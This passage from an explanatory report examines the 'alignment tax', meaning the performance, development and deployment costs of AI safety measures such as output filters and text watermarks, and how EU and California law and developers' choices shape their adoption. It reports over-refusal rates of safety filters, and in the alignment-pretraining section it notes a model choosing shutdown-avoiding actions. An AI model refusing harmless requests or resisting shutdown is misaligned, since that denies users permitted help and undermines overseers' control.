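The total would also depend on how common each subject is. Suppose a fifth of conversations involve software, and a hacking filter wrongly blocks 3.4% of them, the same rate as for chemistry. It would block 0.68% of all conversations, nearly twice the share that the chemical-weapons filters did. An operator could therefore see more harmless requests blocked as its models improved, even if every filter became more accurate.

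The available figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. In the 2025 work, the filters for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, while a version for a wider range of weapons had a false-positive rate of 1.74%. These versions followed different constitutions, so the wider range may not explain the difference. The 2026 system also covered the wider range and refused only 0.05% of traffic.

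That low rate was partly to be expected, because in the three earlier designs Cunningham and colleagues set the main filters' thresholds to flag 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations. When an operator fixes the refusal rate in advance, the difficulty of covering more subjects mainly causes the filter to miss more harmful answers. To test whether covering more subjects itself causes more wrong refusals, researchers would have to add subjects to one filter while keeping its size and the share of harmful answers it catches the same.

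## What the costs mean for who adopts safety measures

Companies adopt a safety measure more readily when it reduces performance less, but a small loss has not always been enough to persuade them. Text watermarks are among the constraints that reduce performance least, yet OpenAI left its own unused for about three years, until European law required marking. How the performance loss changes with model size mainly affects who bears it. If the loss shrinks as models grow, people who run small models lose the most, relatively. If it stays the same or grows, the largest developers have the most to gain from weakening the measure.

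### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the costs of safety into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. If making up for that loss means always sampling two answers, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort of building the safety measure, including researchers' time and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is safe enough to release.

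These taxes can change in different ways as models grow. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and he thought aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. The development tax would then be a smaller share of the total for larger models, although he added that companies put more effort into aligning expensive ones. The delay depended mostly on experience. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and Leike thought getting a fairly good model would take three with the infrastructure in place.

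A constraint can impose a low tax of one kind and a high tax of another. For example, running a probe on a model's activations takes almost no computation, but an operator has to train a new probe for each new model, which could delay a release.

Leike argues that competition makes companies sensitive to performance taxes. Customers can easily switch between models they rent over the internet, so being even 10% more expensive than a rival might be too much. A company without rivals also has an incentive to avoid these taxes, though a weaker one, because a less capable model is worth less to its customers.

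The argument is weaker where nobody is competing for customers. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. If that research takes computation worth 1% of a new model's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises the total to only 11%. Enforced standards would also weaken the argument, because a company that adopted costly safety measures would no longer lose customers to one that didn't. *Alignment tax*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating, and trying to reduce it.

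### How the required spending changes with capability

The cost of safety can change as AI improves, so a single percentage can't describe it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's "safety tax function" gives the safety spending needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, as a share of capability spending. Some problems need solving only once. For example, builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because new systems bring new ways to attack them. Many are a mixture, with a costly period followed by cheaper upkeep.

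The table shows three invented cases.

| Capability spending | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share, problem solved once | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Safety share, steady upkeep | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety share, costly middle period | 5% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

In the last row, the share rises from 5% for the smallest projects to 20% for mid-sized ones, then falls to 2% for the largest. The peak matters most for adoption, because developers who would accept 5% may refuse 20%. Most studies of constraints on generation compare so few model sizes that they could miss such a peak.

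The required share in each row would also be lower in a society that tolerated more accidents. A developer can therefore appear to have found a more efficient safety method when it has only accepted a lower safety standard, much as a watermark appears to do less harm when it is too weak to detect.

### Can a safety measure pay for itself?

The adoption problem would disappear if safety measures made models better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this has already happened with training on human feedback. That training made models less toxic and much more useful, and all the major AI companies adopted it, including some that the essay describes as hardly caring about alignment. The essay also cites the alignment bonus that Bai and colleagues found in models above roughly 10 billion parameters.

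One commenter on the essay objects that human feedback rewards answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and the gain in usefulness may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. A company that rewarded only helpfulness might get an even more capable model, so rewarding harmlessness would still have a positive tax. Another commenter points out that money spent on alignment could have gone to whatever improves capability most cheaply. By that standard, a safety method has a negative tax only if it is also the cheapest way to improve capability.

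A third objection is that even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, a safe version of a very powerful system could remain harder to build than a dangerous one. The writers accept this and say they are looking for methods that also make the safe version easier to build.

Newer evidence from training shows a small positive tax. *Alignment Pretraining* trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. On questions about situations such as avoiding shutdown, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, down from 45%. Its average performance on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit, which would lower the development tax for a company that already has a partly trained model.

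The constraints on generation that most clearly improve performance have uses besides safety. Format masks can raise small models' accuracy, and a small safety guide can speed up a large model by drafting its text. Operators have reasons to adopt these measures even if they don't care about safety.

A watermark does little for the person reading the answer. It can help the company that runs the model, because a rival's model trained on watermarked text may pick up a detectable trace of the mark. Most of the other benefits go to people who want to know where a text came from, such as teachers and publishers, and they aren't necessarily the company's customers.

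### If the cost falls with model size

Large developers would then face the smallest relative increase in computation. An output filter with 8 billion parameters adds only 2% to the computation of a 400-billion-parameter model, but it would add 267% on a phone running a 3-billion-parameter model. Memory would also be a problem on the phone, since at 4 bits per parameter the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes and the filter another 4.

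Small models can also lose a larger share of their accuracy, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model did in Ray's tests of answer-only JSON masks. A person who runs a model at home may not be able to switch to a larger one, because their computer can't hold it.

Development costs add to the difference. Suppose a filter costs $10 million to build and test. A company that answers 10 billion requests a year pays a tenth of a cent per request in the first year, while one that answers 10 million pays a dollar. Small companies can avoid most of the development cost by using a filter that someone else has released, though they still have to pay to run it.

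Safety measures are hardest to enforce on the people for whom their relative cost is highest. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights controls the software that samples its text and can remove a watermark or filter. If that cost falls with model size, safety measures would therefore tend to be concentrated in large hosted services.

The harm from leaving small models without safety measures depends on the type of misuse. A small model may be too weak to give useful help with a chemical weapon, so leaving it unfiltered may do little harm. But a small model can write a passable school essay or reword one that a larger model wrote, so watermarking the largest models is less useful if small models remain unmarked.

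### If the cost holds steady or rises

If a safety measure adds the same percentage to every company's costs, companies with larger budgets pay more for it in dollars. A company that spends $5 billion a year on running its models would pay $50 million for a measure that adds 1%, while a company that spends $2 million would pay $200,000 for one that adds 10%. The larger company would save 250 times as much money by removing its measure, even though that measure adds a much smaller percentage to its costs.

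If the percentage rises with size, the difference in extra cost between small and large models grows quickly. In the earlier example of a constraint with a fixed penalty in loss, recovering the lost performance took 9% more training computation at 1 billion parameters and 54% more at 100 billion. If the smaller model cost $100,000 to train and the larger one $10 million, the extra computation would cost $9,000 and $5.4 million respectively.

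Large developers would have the strongest reason to drop such a measure or weaken it. Customers would notice a missing feature, but they can't easily tell when a company has lowered a watermark's delta or raised a filter's threshold. Developers could also apply the measure more selectively, for example by watermarking only a reasoning model's final answer.

A safety constraint that barely lowers a model's average score can still put its developer at a competitive disadvantage, because errors compound in tasks with many steps. Suppose a model completes each step of a 100-step programming job correctly 99.5% of the time, a constraint lowers that to 99.3%, and a single mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the share of jobs completed falls from 61% to 50%. Customers who pay for long jobs might then move to a rival, even though those who send only short questions would hardly notice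 the constraint.

The hardest tasks can also be the reason people buy a new model. If an older, cheaper model handles routine questions equally well, buyers have reason to pay more only for better performance on harder ones. A developer may then care more about losing 2 points on a difficult mathematics test than on a test of general knowledge.

### What developers have done about filters

Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote the post, uses the company's image generator DALL·E 2 as his example of a safety measure that puts a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI launched it with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people used them. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. The example still shows that someone inside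 a major developer thought blocking requests made its product less competitive.

Anthropic has published figures for computation and wrongful refusals. Its researchers sharply reduced wrongful refusals after an early prototype refused far too often. When the company turned on filters to block weapons questions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they would cause refusals only on a very narrow range of topics.

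The design that cut the added computation to about 1% came after the first deployment, so it can't explain that deployment. The company acted under its own safety policy because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Filters that need less computation may do more to keep a measure in place, or to extend it to more models, than to prompt its first use.

Such policies can depend on what competitors do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where the European Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed its safety code for general-purpose AI discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Under these clauses, a company could consider deploying less safely if competitors began releasing unsafe models. The AI Office said companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. The clauses support Leike's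 view that companies are reluctant to make sacrifices for safety when their rivals don't.

### Google and OpenAI made different choices about watermarks

Google had added SynthID-Text to its Gemini models by 2024, before any European requirement applied, and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. According to InfoQ (2026), Google also released the text version for others to use.

OpenAI also had a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year. Staff disagreed about releasing it. Doing so seemed responsible, but it could reduce revenue because some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

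The reported obstacle was therefore the watermark's purpose, which is to reveal that text came from ChatGPT. Users who want to hide that they used ChatGPT have a reason to dislike even a watermark that does no harm to the text, and making it easier to detect would strengthen their objection. Google may have worried less about losing some chatbot users because it earns most of its money from other products, but its public results don't show why it went ahead with watermarking.

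In October 2026, OpenAI changed course and planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks, but not by default anywhere else. Businesses that use its models through the API can switch the watermark on in any country (for both points, see Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the change as a response to the EU's AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

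OpenAI's initial rollout covers only the region where the law applies, which is good evidence that the legal duty was the deciding factor, though OpenAI says it started in one region to learn from real use. If poor quality or high running costs had been the main obstacle, a better watermark would have removed it everywhere at once.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide, which is more widely than the law requires. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives a practical reason: the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The company says the watermark has a negligible effect on speed, adds no tokens and doesn't change the price.

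Anthropic also reports that its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it doesn't publish figures. Ye and colleagues found small losses of factual accuracy with a similar watermark, so Anthropic's could cause a loss too small for readers to notice. Anthropic says the watermark has no word choice to influence where only one word is right, which should limit such errors.

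Some customers object for reasons that accuracy tests don't measure. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could write its own announcement, have Claude tidy it up, and end up with a document that carries an AI watermark. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

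### Marking laws in the EU and California

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a later regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

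The Act requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also weigh the type of content, the cost and the current state of the technology. They must still mark their output, but the Act doesn't set a detection rate they have to reach. If a large model leaves few free choices of wording, its provider can protect the quality of the text and accept weaker detection, which disadvantages people who want to identify the text.

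A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission announced the final version in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and about 190 organisations had signed it by the time Anthropic described its watermark in August. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Pedreschi, Riess and colleagues, 2026), signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be unreliable. Very short text is exempt. Images and formatted documents generally need signed metadata as well, but plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata.

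OpenAI's results show how weak a compliant watermark might be. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and Rijo reports that changing a quarter of the words reduced it to 17%. The code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts because of such errors, and OpenAI accepts applications only from researchers and expert organisations.

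Critics also argued that watermarking must make text worse because it influences the choice of words. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The experiments on medical and factual questions don't support such a general claim, since some watermarks at detectable strengths caused errors in longer answers too. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, is closer to the evidence. It concludes that marking doesn't significantly lower text quality and takes little computation compared with generating the text. This conclusion is about available methods in general, and a provider could still choose one that harms quality.

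Small companies get some relief in the EU but no exemption from marking. Under the code, simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized firms, including startups. The law firm PLMJ notes that the duty to document compliance takes a signatory's size and resources into account. A company can also rely on a mark provided by its model supplier or another firm, though it remains responsible for the result. Relying on such a mark could remove most of the development cost for a small business that rents a large model.

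These allowances depend on the size of the company, which may not match the size of the model it uses. A startup may rent one of the largest models, while a phone manufacturer with billions in revenue may put a very small one on its devices. If watermarks did more harm to small models, the manufacturer's model would be among those most affected, but the manufacturer would not qualify for the simplified rules.

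California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, but it covers images, video and audio, not text. Its requirement for hidden marks takes technical feasibility into account. The act applies only to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, so it exempts small providers, while the EU includes them and reduces their paperwork.

Neither approach easily reaches a person who generates text privately with a downloaded model. Puccetti calls open-weight models an additional challenge because individuals can retrain them. Model developers can join the code voluntarily, and it encourages them to help the companies that build on their models. A developer could train a mark into the weights before release so that users wouldn't have to add one, but later retraining might weaken or remove it.
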